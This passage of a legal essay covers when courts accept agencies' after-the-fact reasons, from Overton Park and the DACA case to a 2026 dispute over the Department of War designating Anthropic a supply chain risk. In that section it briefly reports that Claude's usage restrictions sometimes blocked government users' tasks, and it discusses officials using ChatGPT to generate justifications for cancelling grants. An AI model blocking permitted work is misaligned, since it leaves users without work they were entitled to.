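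A flexible rule gives judges more power, which worried Silberman. Judges may accept late defences of policies they like and insist on the strict rule for policies they dislike. Murphy answers that judges already have this freedom. His *Chenery's Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating* (2018) describes courts that look for ways around the rule, with or without acknowledging it. If courts will accept some later explanations anyway, he would rather they said so and gave their own reasons.

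## Which later explanations courts accept

Judges openly accept many later explanations, though Murphy may be right that they also sometimes get around the contemporaneous-reasons rule without admitting it. The rule allows an agency to explain more fully a reason it gave at the time, or to decide the question again. Much of the litigation is therefore about whether an agency's new document clarifies its original reason or invents a new one.

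### Elaboration, new reason and new decision

A late explanation can elaborate on a reason the agency already gave, offer a new reason for the same decision, or form part of a new decision. An elaboration can add detail or point to evidence, but the reason for the decision stays the same. Only someone with the power to decide the question can make a new decision.

The company released its model because tests showed that it gave a novice intruder no real help. If the company later describes how many novices it tested and what tools they had, it is elaborating on that reason. If it defends the release by arguing that equally capable models were free to download, it is giving a new reason. The board could still rely on that argument in a new decision to keep the model available.

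When an agency submits a document explaining a decision it has already made, a judge first asks which decision the document is meant to defend. If it is the original decision, the judge compares the document with what the agency said at the time. Neither step depends on whether the later reason is good. The comparison is difficult when the agency said almost nothing at the time, or when its reason appears only in internal files.

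### Agencies that explained too little

In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a motorway through a park in Memphis. A statute forbade this if there was a "feasible and prudent" alternative, but the Secretary made no findings about alternatives. When opponents sued, the government produced sworn written statements to explain his choice. The Supreme Court dismissed them as post hoc rationalizations and told the trial judge to review the record the Secretary had used. If the record did not reveal his reasons, the judge could make officials testify. The justices said that courts must view such late explanations critically because they would also be partly after the fact.

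In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official, had refused permission for a new bank in a short letter saying that the area did not need one. An appeals court wanted a trial judge to rehear the whole matter, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It held that if the letter explained too little for a court to review, the judge could get a further explanation from the Comptroller, even by affidavit. However, the Comptroller had already given the reason that decided the matter, and the court had to judge the refusal on that reason alone.

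In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the federal insurer of private pensions had ordered a steel company to take back pension plans the insurer had taken over. An appeals court faulted the insurer's procedures, but the Supreme Court upheld the order. The Court said that when an agency's explanation is inadequate, a court may ask for a fuller one, as long as it describes the agency's reasoning when it acted.

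After *Camp*, some agencies thought they could explain a decision for the first time in court. One was the Joint Board for the Enrollment of Actuaries, which certifies actuaries for private pension plans. In January 1976 it adopted standards for experienced actuaries that were much tougher than the statutory minimum. The APA required it to publish a concise statement of the regulations' basis and purpose, but it published none. Two months later it attached a "statement of reasons" to a motion to dismiss a lawsuit brought by actuaries.

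In *Tabor v. Joint Board for the Enrollment of Actuaries* (1977), the D.C. Circuit refused to consider this statement and struck down the regulations. The judges thought documents written for a lawsuit might be unreliable. They also pointed out that the actuaries had been unable to file a sensible request for reconsideration, which would have been cheaper and quicker than suing, because they didn't know the Board's reasons. The court distinguished *Overton Park* and *Camp* because neither involved the APA's duty to publish reasons for a regulation. Late testimony had been the only way to make review possible in *Overton Park*, but in *Tabor* the court could enforce that duty instead.

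### The two DACA memoranda

The leading modern case is the US Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2012 the department had created Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA), which let unauthorized immigrants who had come to the country as children apply for two years' renewable protection from deportation. This protection made them eligible for work permits and some federal benefits. About 700,000 people took part.

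In September 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions advised the Department of Homeland Security that DACA was unlawful, relying on an appeals court's ruling against a similar programme for parents. The next day Elaine Duke, the department's acting head, issued a memorandum ending DACA. She summarized the litigation and Sessions's letter, and gave the programme's illegality as her only reason for ending it.

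Three trial courts ruled against Duke. One of them, in Washington, found her explanation of the illegality too conclusory, but gave the department 90 days to explain it more fully in a memorandum. In June 2018, nine months after Duke's decision, her successor Kirstjen Nielsen wrote that she declined to disturb the decision and explained why she thought it was sound. She repeated that DACA was illegal, and added that even if it was not, its legality was in serious doubt and the department should avoid legally questionable policies. Her policy reasons were that relief for a whole class of immigrants should come from Congress, that officials should use their discretion case by case, and that the government should signal that it would enforce the law against everyone. She wrote that these reasons outweighed the interests of people who had come to rely on DACA.

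Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, held that Nielsen could elaborate on Duke's reasons for ending DACA but not add new ones, because she had chosen to leave Duke's decision in place. The government had told the trial court that her memorandum was "additional explanation for [Duke's] decision". Nielsen could have relied on new reasons if she had made a new decision to end DACA.

Roberts then compared the two memoranda reason by reason. Both Duke and Nielsen had relied on illegality. Nielsen's legal doubt was a related but different ground, because an agency that believes its policy is illegal presumably has to act, while an agency that is unsure can choose whether to act. Duke had never made that choice. Roberts could not find Nielsen's policy reasons in Duke's memorandum, in Sessions's letter or in the appeals court's legal analysis. The Court refused to consider the legal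 doubt or the policy reasons.

Without Nielsen's reasons, the decision failed. The appeals court had objected to the work permits and benefits, not to the protection from deportation, and Duke had ended both without considering whether to keep only the protection. She also had not considered the people who had started degrees, careers and businesses because of DACA. Nielsen had addressed their reliance on the program, and her policy reasons applied to protection from deportation as well as to benefits. The comparison of illegality with doubt about legality also shows how little counts as elaboration. A later reason can concern the same subject as the original and still be new if it depends on a judgment the official did not make.

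### Kavanaugh's objection

Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the Court should have considered Nielsen's memorandum, and that the memorandum justified ending DACA. In his view, the rule against later reasons applies to explanations from lawyers and judges. The Court had refused explanations from lawyers in *State Farm* and several earlier cases, but Nielsen headed the department and had full power to keep or end DACA. He quoted a 2006 opinion by Merrick Garland, then a D.C. Circuit judge, that the rule "is not a time barrier which freezes an agency's exercise of its judgment". He also found it odd to ignore a cabinet secretary's explanation and then send the case back so that her department could explain itself. He thought the only practical effect would be delay, because the department could relabel her memorandum and issue it again.

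Roberts replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". In *Overton Park* the Court had refused affidavits from agency officials, not just arguments from lawyers. Roberts also cited Garland's opinion, because Garland had allowed the agency to amplify a conclusory statement it had already made. But Garland wrote that an agency may further articulate "its reasoning", which could mean only its original reasoning or could include reasoning it developed later.

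Kavanaugh also argued that *Overton Park* and *Camp* concerned individual decisions, where a court looks back at how the agency treated particular parties. Ending DACA was a general policy for the future, and he knew of no Supreme Court case that had refused an agency's official explanation of such a policy. Roberts answered that nobody had cited authority for limiting the rule this way and that the government had not asked for such a limit. The D.C. Circuit had rejected much the same limit in *Tabor*, reasoning that a regulation depends on the agency's policy judgment at least as much as an individual order does.

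Kavanaugh's argument is stronger if the rule rests on delegation alone, because Congress had given the decision to the Secretary and the later explanation came from the Secretary. The majority therefore needed other grounds. Roberts wrote that requiring a new decision lets the public respond in time, gives people confidence that the reasons are not just convenient for the lawsuit, and spares courts and challengers from chasing "a moving target".

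He said little about how these concerns applied to DACA. Eidelson (2020) supplies some of the facts in *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents*, though he was not neutral, having represented some of the challengers. The White House had told the public that the president supported the policy and that ending it was "a legal decision". It kept to this message even after Nielsen had given her policy reasons in court, where hardly anyone noticed them. Eidelson argues that if she had made a new decision to end DACA on policy grounds, far more people would have reacted, the department might have had to allow another six-month wind-down, and the pending lawsuits would probably have become moot.

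We can only guess how the public would have reacted. But the government complained that a new decision would "reset this protracted litigation", which suggests that a new decision would have differed from the old one in more than its label. The government wanted to rely on the new reasons while keeping the old decision. Justice Samuel Alito, who also dissented, was more worried about delay than Kavanaugh was. He objected that the courts had kept DACA in place for an entire presidential term without holding that the government could not end it.

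### When a second memorandum is a new decision

Two years later the department gave a second explanation in the form the Court had asked for. Under the Migrant Protection Protocols, it had been sending some migrants from other countries back to Mexico since January 2019 to wait for their immigration hearings. A new Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, ended the programme in a memorandum on June 1, 2021. In August a trial court set his decision aside, partly because he had not explained it adequately. On October 29, while the government's appeal was pending, he issued a four-page memorandum with a 39-page addendum. He wrote that he was "hereby terminating" the programme and superseding and rescinding the June memorandum.

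The Fifth Circuit's *State of Texas v. Biden* (2021) treated the October documents as explanations of a single "Termination Decision" made in June. The US Supreme Court reversed that ruling 5–4 in *Biden v. Texas* (2022). Roberts, again writing for the majority, said that each memorandum was itself an act that bound the department's staff, not an explanation of a separate, abstract decision. Because Mayorkas had made a new decision in October, he could rely on new reasons for the same result.

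The Fifth Circuit had also complained that Mayorkas never seriously reconsidered. A month before the October memorandum, he had announced that he intended to end the programme again. Roberts replied that officials may come to a question with a policy preference, and that the announcement came more than six weeks after the trial court's ruling, long enough for genuine reconsideration. The addendum gives Roberts's view some support, because in it Mayorkas discussed matters that the trial judge had found missing. He also discussed what he regarded as the strongest argument for keeping the programme, which was that far fewer migrants had arrived at the southern border after it began.

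Critics of the DACA ruling had said there was no meaningful difference between a new reason for an old action and a new reason for a new action. *Biden v. Texas* gives them some support, since the October memorandum counted as a new action largely because one sentence in it rescinded the June memorandum. But the difference still had consequences. Mayorkas gave up his June decision and its explanation, and challengers could attack the October decision separately. Making a new decision only allows the new reasons to be considered, and the Supreme Court left it to the trial court to decide whether his were adequate.

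Kavanaugh joined the majority this time. Eidelson had used the distinction against the Trump administration in the DACA case and now used it to support the Biden administration. His *Brief of Professor Benjamin Eidelson as Amicus Curiae in Support of Reversal* argued that the October memorandum was a legally effective action, not a post hoc rationalization.

### Reasons that were only in the files

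Nielsen's policy reasons did not appear in the record of Duke's decision. The question is harder when an agency recorded its reason at the time but did not tell the person affected, as in the D.C. Circuit's *Olivares v. Transportation Security Administration* (2016).

Alberto Ardila Olivares, a Venezuelan pilot, served a prison sentence in the United States for a drug conspiracy and was deported in 2010. In 2014 he applied to train at a flight school in France so that he could fly large American-registered aircraft. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had approved similar training for him in 2011 but had since tightened its background checks. On November 5 it rejected him by email, saying only that it was "unable to determine" that he was not a threat to aviation or national security. The APA requires an agency that denies an application to briefly state its grounds, but the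 court found that the TSA had merely repeated the words of the statute.

Olivares sued in January 2015. In March, Andrea Vara, the official who had rejected him, signed a sworn declaration explaining that investigators had found his drug conviction, a Massachusetts address he appeared to have kept after his deportation, and evidence linking him to arms trafficking in the 1990s. She had concluded that he consistently disregarded the law and might use his training to help a criminal enterprise. The TSA also gave the court the results of its investigation and its internal messages about the application.

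The court accepted the explanation. It acknowledged that Vara's declaration was a "post-hoc account" but found that it contained "no new rationalizations" and only explained documents that already existed. Olivares did not dispute that the declaration was authentic or that Vara had made the decision. The judges saw no point in sending the case back so the TSA could put the same explanation in a letter.

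This seems right for the facts in the file, but less certain for how Vara weighed them. In the declaration, she said she had considered the age of the arms evidence and decided the incidents were not isolated. The court described her reasons as "implicit" in the documents, but an official looking back through a file can easily find the argument she now needs. The outcome was also unfair to Olivares, who told the court that the Massachusetts address was his brother's. If the TSA had mentioned the address in its email, he could have said so before going to court. The TSA's lawyer conceded that none of the material was too sensitive to disclose.

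The judges warned agencies not to count on rescuing their decisions this way. They said that if agencies kept ignoring the duty to give reasons, courts might demand stronger proof that the later reasons were the real ones, or require agencies to give the affected person their reasons at the time of the decision. *Olivares* is hard to reconcile with *Tabor*, where the same court refused to let an agency cure its breach of a similar duty. The best distinction is that the TSA produced files from before its decision, while the Board in *Tabor* produced no explanation from before it adopted its regulations.

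### English law

English judges also distinguish explaining a reason from replacing it, but they leave more to discretion. The leading case is the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995). A man who had moved from Greece asked the council for housing. Council staff wrote to Greece to check his story and received no reply. The council decided that he had made himself homeless intentionally, which allowed it to refuse him, and gave its reasons in a letter. After he sued, an official swore that the real reason was a different one, that he had accommodation available in Greece.

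The court refused this evidence and overturned the decision. Lord Justice Hutchison wrote that evidence about reasons should generally provide "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction". A court might let an authority correct a copying error or clear up an ambiguous phrase. But the statute required the council to give its reasons along with its decision, so that the applicant would know why he had lost and whether to challenge it. Hutchison thought that letting authorities rewrite their reasons would encourage sloppy work and lengthen hearings, because officials would be cross-examined about what they had really thought. The council could not use the later reason even though nobody had accused the official of lying and it may well have been the real reason.

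In *Nash v Chelsea College Of Art & Design* (2001), Mr Justice Stanley Burnton of the England and Wales High Court drew a list of considerations from the case law. Aletta Nash, an art student, claimed that her examiners had not properly considered her difficulties that year, which included the deaths of her mother and grandmother. A college committee spent a day and a half on her appeal in June 2000 and rejected it. The college's first letter discussed only some inconsistencies in the examiners' minutes. In October, a few days after she sued, the head of the college sent a second letter with reasons for rejecting her main complaints. He had not sat on the committee, and the judge assumed that lawyers had helped to draft the letter.

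Burnton wrote that where a statute requires an authority to give reasons with its decision, a court will accept later evidence of them only exceptionally, if at all. In other cases, the court should consider whether the later reasons are consistent with the earlier ones, whether they are clearly the reasons of the whole committee, and whether there is a real risk that someone composed them afterwards to support the result. It should also consider how late the reasons came and in what circumstances. Judges should be especially careful with reasons first given after a lawsuit has begun, but more tolerant of those given in letters while the two sides are trying to clarify the decision. Burnton also thought courts should be stricter when important rights are at stake, as in asylum cases, and should not expect a part-time lay chairman to write like a lawyer.

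Burnton accepted the second letter with "considerable hesitation". It filled an obvious gap in the first and did not contradict it. The two sides' lawyers had already been discussing a fuller explanation, the committee's chairman swore that the letter was accurate, and the dispute could have only a marginal effect on Nash's degree. Burnton placed the case at the extreme end of what a court should accept. The England and Wales Court of Appeal refused Nash permission to appeal in *Nash v Chelsea College Of Art & Design* (2002). It also stressed that the two letters did not conflict. By then everyone who had taken the decision had confirmed the second letter. Their confirmation is weak evidence, because they were asked to endorse a finished justification of their own decision after someone had challenged it.

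English courts can be much stricter when a statute requires written reasons. Landmark Chambers' *Ioannou v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2014) reproduces a judge's warning to planning inspectors who tried to explain their decisions in witness statements. He wrote that a statement "should not be a backdoor second decision letter", and he would have excluded it even if it only clarified the original. An official in Vara's position would have struggled to rely on a later explanation before that judge.

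In England, as in the United States, an authority can address faulty reasons by making a new decision. A parish council challenged planning permission for 25 houses in an area where policy allowed about 12. According to Local Government Lawyer's *When a decision maker gives retro reasons*, the official record wrongly treated the proposal as consistent with the policy, and the planning authority brought evidence that everyone at the meeting had known it was not. The Court of Appeal held that the judge should not have relied on that evidence. By then the authority had decided again, this time admitting that the houses broke the policy and explaining why it would allow them anyway. The new decision stood, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) reports. The blog describes the English approach as a bargain in which judges rarely hear witnesses in these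 cases and usually accept a public authority's version of the facts, but in return hold the authority to its formal records.

### The European Union and Canada

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) explains that the Court of Justice requires an institution to set out its reasoning "in a clear and unequivocal fashion" and treats inadequate reasons as a separate procedural defect. An institution can therefore lose a case even if its decision was otherwise lawful. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the Court held that an institution must in principle give its reasons to the person affected at the same time as the decision, and that if it gives none, it cannot cure the defect by revealing them during the lawsuit. Olivares would probably have won under this rule,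 whatever was in the TSA's files.

Canada used to be more lenient. In *Alberta (Information and Privacy Commissioner) v. Alberta Teachers' Association* (2011), a statute gave the province's privacy commissioner 90 days to complete an inquiry unless he notified the parties of an extension. He took 22 months to notify them. The association did not object until it went to court, so the commissioner's office had never given reasons on the point. The Supreme Court of Canada looked at the office's decisions in other cases, found reasons the office could have given in this one, and upheld the inquiry. This was fair because the association had objected late, the problem Wright complained of on the 1998 American panel. The Court also warned judges not to use the approach to replace an agency's bad reasoning with their own.

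The Supreme Court of Canada repeated the warning in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). It said judges should read an agency's reasons in light of the record, but if they still find a fundamental gap or an unreasonable chain of analysis, they should not ordinarily supply their own reasons to uphold the decision. Doing so could let the agency escape its duty to justify the decision to the person it affects. The Court added that any contrary reading of *Alberta Teachers* was mistaken.

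The four systems are strict about different things. EU law is the strictest about telling the affected person the reasons along with the decision, and English law comes close where a statute requires this. American courts were more forgiving in *Olivares*. Since the DACA case, however, they have been stricter than English courts about adding a ground to a decision the agency has already explained, because an English judge may exceptionally allow an authority to "correct or add to" its reasons. *Vavilov* brought Canada close to the American position on courts that supply missing reasons, but it gives less guidance on officials who later offer their own explanations.

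### A working test for later explanations

If the agency has properly made a new decision, its new reasons count from the date of that decision. If it is still defending the old decision, a judge can ask who gave the explanation and when, whether the reason can be traced to the earlier record, and whether it is consistent with what the agency said at the time.

The best person to explain a decision is whoever made it. Vara, for example, could say what she had concluded about Olivares. Holding the right office is not enough, since Nielsen held it and could offer only her "understanding" of what Duke had written. A committee's explanation should represent the views of the whole committee, and in *Nash* the judge was uneasy about relying on the chairman alone. A lawyer's explanation is worth considering only if it reports a reason the decision maker actually had.

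Timing affects how suspicious a judge should be, but no fixed number of days separates good explanations from bad ones. Nash's college took about three months to explain itself, the TSA nearly five, and Westminster council five or six. The agency's situation matters more, because it has less reason to tailor its account in ordinary correspondence than in a lawsuit. It has the most reason once a court has told it what was wrong with its original explanation, as three courts had done before Nielsen wrote.

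Traceability should usually count most, because it is the hardest to fabricate afterwards. The judge looks for something written before or at the time of the decision that shows the decision-maker relied on the reason. A useful fact somewhere in the file is not enough. The road safety agency in *State Farm* may have had plenty of information about small cars, but that would not show that it rejected airbags because of small cars. This requirement makes the test stricter than Shapiro and Murphy's proposal, which would let an agency use a later reason if the information behind it had been open to public scrutiny.

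Whether a later explanation is consistent depends on what the agency originally said. If the agency gave no reason on a point, a later explanation may supply one, as in *Nash*. If it gave one reason and now offers another, courts should reject the new one even if the official sincerely believes it. Suppose Westminster council had found a note, dated before its letter, proving that it had refused the man because of his accommodation in Greece. That reason would be traceable, but the note would also prove that the council had given him a false reason.

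## Stated reasons that were not the real reasons

The contemporaneous-reasons rule stops an agency from changing its explanation after it acts, but the first explanation may still be false. An official who knows that a court will consider only the reasons she writes down now has an incentive to give those the court is most likely to uphold, even if she decided for some other reason. Lawyers call a stated reason that was not the real one a *pretext*. The agency's files may not expose it, because an official who means to mislead can avoid writing the real reason down.

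Most cases are less clear than an outright pretext. A minister may believe that a safety regulation will save lives and also hope that it will please voters. If she publishes only the first reason, her explanation is incomplete but not false. Judges therefore usually assume that a stated reason is the real one and ask whether it is adequate. To catch a pretext, they need a way to tell a false explanation from an incomplete one without questioning every official about her motives.

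### The census case

The Supreme Court's main decision on stated reasons that were not the real ones is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. He said the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States, cities and advocacy organizations sued, partly because they expected the question to discourage immigrant households from responding.

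The government's first set of documents matched Ross's account. He then added a memorandum acknowledging that he had begun considering a citizenship question soon after taking office in early 2017, and that his department had asked the Justice Department whether it would request one. Further documents showed that his staff had first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General directly.

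Chief Justice Roberts and the four other conservative justices thought the decision was reasonable on its merits, since Ross could weigh better citizenship data against an uncertain loss of responses. But Roberts and the four liberal justices sent the decision back because Ross's explanation was "incongruent with what the record reveals about the agency's priorities and decisionmaking process". The Court wanted "genuine justifications for important decisions", which judges and the public could examine. With the deadline for printing the forms approaching, the administration dropped the citizenship question.

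The test is narrow. Roberts accepted that officials may take office with policy preferences, act partly for political reasons and have unstated motives. Judges should also keep to the agency's own record unless there is a strong showing of bad faith, an exception the Court had recognized in *Overton Park*.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, objected that the Court had never before rejected a decision solely because it doubted that an adequate reason was sincere. He thought the evidence showed at most that Ross also had other reasons. He warned that a judge who distrusted an administration could make innocent facts look like a conspiracy, and that opponents of any policy would now have an incentive to allege pretext. Justice Alito wrote separately that courts had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were his real ones.

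Thomas was right that the inquiry is intrusive and tempting to abuse, but without it the contemporaneous-reasons rule would lose much of its purpose. A court that reviews an invented reason is not reviewing the judgment Congress assigned to the agency, because the agency did not make that judgment. The census documents also show why judges cannot always trust the first record an agency gives them.

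### The Anthropic designation, day by day

The same test came up in a 2026 dispute between the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what happened next in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

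On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said nothing to suggest that it was unsafe or insecure. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

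On Friday, February 27, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He wrote that he was directing his department to designate it a supply chain risk, that no military contractor could do any business with it, and that the decision was final.

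Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the justification in a four-page memorandum dated Monday, March 2. He argued mainly that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the company might introduce vulnerabilities through modifications the department would struggle to detect. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press, and when one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad.

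On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The company received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued on March 9. It filed two lawsuits because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the statutes to the D.C. Circuit.

Michael then explained the decision again in two sworn declarations for Lin. In the first, on March 17, he said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. He also relied on an internal message in which Amodei had criticized the department. But the news article that revealed the message came out on March 4, so the message could hardly have influenced a decision made the day before. In the second, on March 24, he no longer claimed that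 Anthropic might interfere during an operation and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The department's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

### How Judge Lin found pretext

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She held that the designation was unlawful on several grounds and that the reasons for it "appear pretextual".

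Lin's evidence included the dates of the government's documents. Except for a contractor's preliminary report of February 26, every document the government offered to support the designation was written on March 2 or 3, or for the lawsuit. The contractor had produced that report two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, and it gave no evidence of the alleged risks. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* to argue that an official may begin with a preferred result. Lin answered that Mayorkas had taken weeks to reconsider a question he had already studied, whereas Michael produced his memorandum on the first working day after Hegseth's announcement. The department had no earlier record of a supply chain concern about Anthropic, despite spending 18 months vetting the company for a Top Secret clearance.

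Speed alone proves little, since officials in a real emergency may have to act first and write down their reasons later. The order of events is stronger evidence. Hegseth called his decision final before anyone had written the risk assessment it was supposed to be based on. The department's regulations also assigned that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing.

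Lin also relied on the government's changes of position. Anthropic had given evidence that it could not reach, alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government's lawyers then defended the designation by citing the danger of a "poisoned" update. Under the test for later explanations, a court could have considered this an elaboration of an earlier reason, because Michael had mentioned hidden modifications in his March 2 memorandum. But the government had abandoned its main reason without reconsidering the designation. If Hegseth had acted because he feared sabotage in the middle of an operation, learning that it was impossible should at least have made him think again. Lin could therefore use the declarations as evidence about the original reason, even where they could not have justified the decision.

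Michael's "very close" email was not in the department's record. Lin admitted it under the exception for bad faith, but said her conclusion did not depend on it. The email seems damning because Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" on March 2. An innocent explanation is that a negotiator might honestly regard a supplier as dangerous until it signs and acceptable afterwards. But the government made this hard to believe by arguing in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model no matter what rights the contract gave the department. If the department feared that, a signed contract would not have reassured it.

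The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so that risk cannot explain why the department singled out Anthropic. The only remaining reason was a lack of trust in the company, which Lin found came mainly from its public criticism. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech. On that claim, the government had to prove that it *would* have taken the same action without the criticism, not just that it *could* have.

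Lin had unusually good evidence of the officials' motives because they had published so much of it. Hegseth and Trump announced their anger on social media, and Michael cited the company's conduct in the press in his formal memorandum. If they had kept quiet and waited six weeks, she would have had much less evidence.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

The government won the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

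The statute before Lin covers the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, while the 2018 Act covers the danger that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Katsas held that the Act's definition includes a supplier with good intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him explaining that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He added that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

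As Katsas read the 2018 Act, an official can openly exclude a supplier for refusing a contract term. To exclude the same supplier under the other statute, he has to claim that it might commit sabotage, so he has more reason to exaggerate.

The majority took the department's reasons largely from Michael's memorandum, written the day before the designation. Those reasons included Anthropic's refusal of the clause, its power to alter the model, and the executive's questions about the operation abroad. The majority gave those questions more weight than Lin had, concluding that they left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had pointed out that Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks for government users. Lin had discussed one such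 problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, finding that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit that it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not use systems that stay "trapped in amber". This resembles the argument in Michael's second declaration. But Michael had also written about Anthropic's ability to change the model on March 2, so the majority could uphold the designation on that ground without relying on a reason given later.

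It is less clear that Hegseth would have acted on that ground alone. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas suggested at the May hearing that the "crazy rhetoric" and the kill switch could be set aside, because the government was still concerned that "the model is unpredictable". That may be a good reason to be careful with AI in general, but it does not explain why the department excluded Anthropic and kept its competitors.

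The 2018 Act also required Hegseth to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. In her case, Lin had found that he stated this conclusion but showed no sign of having considered the alternatives. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that he had chosen "a clean break" to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That reason is sensible, but if the judges had to infer it from his actions, they came close to supplying it themselves, which Frankfurter said a court may not do.

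The majority rejected the First Amendment claim, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and "not based on the company's support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology". Lin had focused on different speech, the company's public criticism of the department during the negotiations. Katsas could be right that nobody punished Anthropic for its views on regulation, and Lin could also be right that the public quarrel turned a contract dispute into a blacklisting.

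The department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, more than two weeks after the designation, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority thought this gave the company a fair chance to respond and made any earlier lack of notice harmless. Like Nielsen's memorandum on DACA, the refusal left the original decision in place, so the department could not use it to add new grounds.

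Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing. In her opinion, she read "manipulate" more narrowly, as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because Congress placed it beside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". On that reading, the Act does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her objection would apply even if all of Hegseth's stated reasons were sincere.

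On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Lin's ruling may not be final either. The government had already appealed her preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

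Thomas might see the two rulings as proof that findings about motive depend on the judge, though much of the disagreement comes from the statutes. Still, judges looking at many of the same events reached conflicting answers about what caused the designation, despite the officials' long public explanations.

### When anyone can generate a reason

Michael took at most a weekend to write his four pages. A language model could have produced forty pages in a few minutes, with a citation for every claim, and could have checked them for the contradictions that later embarrassed the department. An official could ask the model for the best case for a decision she had already made, find the answer convincing and sign it, without intending to deceive anyone.

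Officials have used a language model to help justify decisions. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, scholarly associations challenged the cancellation of more than 1,400 federal humanities grants in April 2025. Evidence showed that a member of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each one related at all to diversity, equity and inclusion. He told it to answer yes or no with an explanation, all in under 120 characters.

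These explanations existed before the cancellations, so a rule about timing would not exclude them. Anyone who read only the answers might think somebody had considered each project separately. The prompt is better evidence of how the government decided, because it shows that the staff member had chosen the ground for cancellation in advance and did not ask about the quality of the scholarship or what the public would lose. Using ChatGPT also raises the delegation problem in a new form, because Congress did not give the judgment to ChatGPT.

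Long explanations used to be some evidence of work. When Mayorkas issued 39 pages on the Migrant Protection Protocols, a reader could infer that people had spent time on the arguments, though not that the arguments had changed anyone's mind. Tetlock's participants, once committed to a view, had to find their own arguments for it. A language model can now do that for people, so a long explanation is much weaker evidence that anyone spent time on the arguments.

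A dated reason still has some value, whoever or whatever drafted it, because it commits the decision maker to a claim that others can test. Because Michael had written that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, the company could show that it could not, and Lin could see when the government stopped making that claim. If Hegseth had given no reason until the lawsuit, his lawyers could have started with the argument about updates.

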